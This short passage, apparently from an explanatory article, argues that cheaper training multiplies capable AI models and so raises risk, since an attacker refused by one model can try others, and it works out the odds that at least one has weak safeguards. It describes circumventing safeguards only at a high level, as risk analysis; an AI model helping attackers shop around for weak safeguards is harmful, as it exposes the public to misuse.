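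Cheap training could also increase the danger by allowing more companies to build capable models, even if no individual model becomes less safe. Timm and colleagues point out that if one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another. If each capable model independently had a one-in-five chance of weak safeguards, the chance that at least one was weak would be 59% with four models and 89% with ten. If a weak model is open, its developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.
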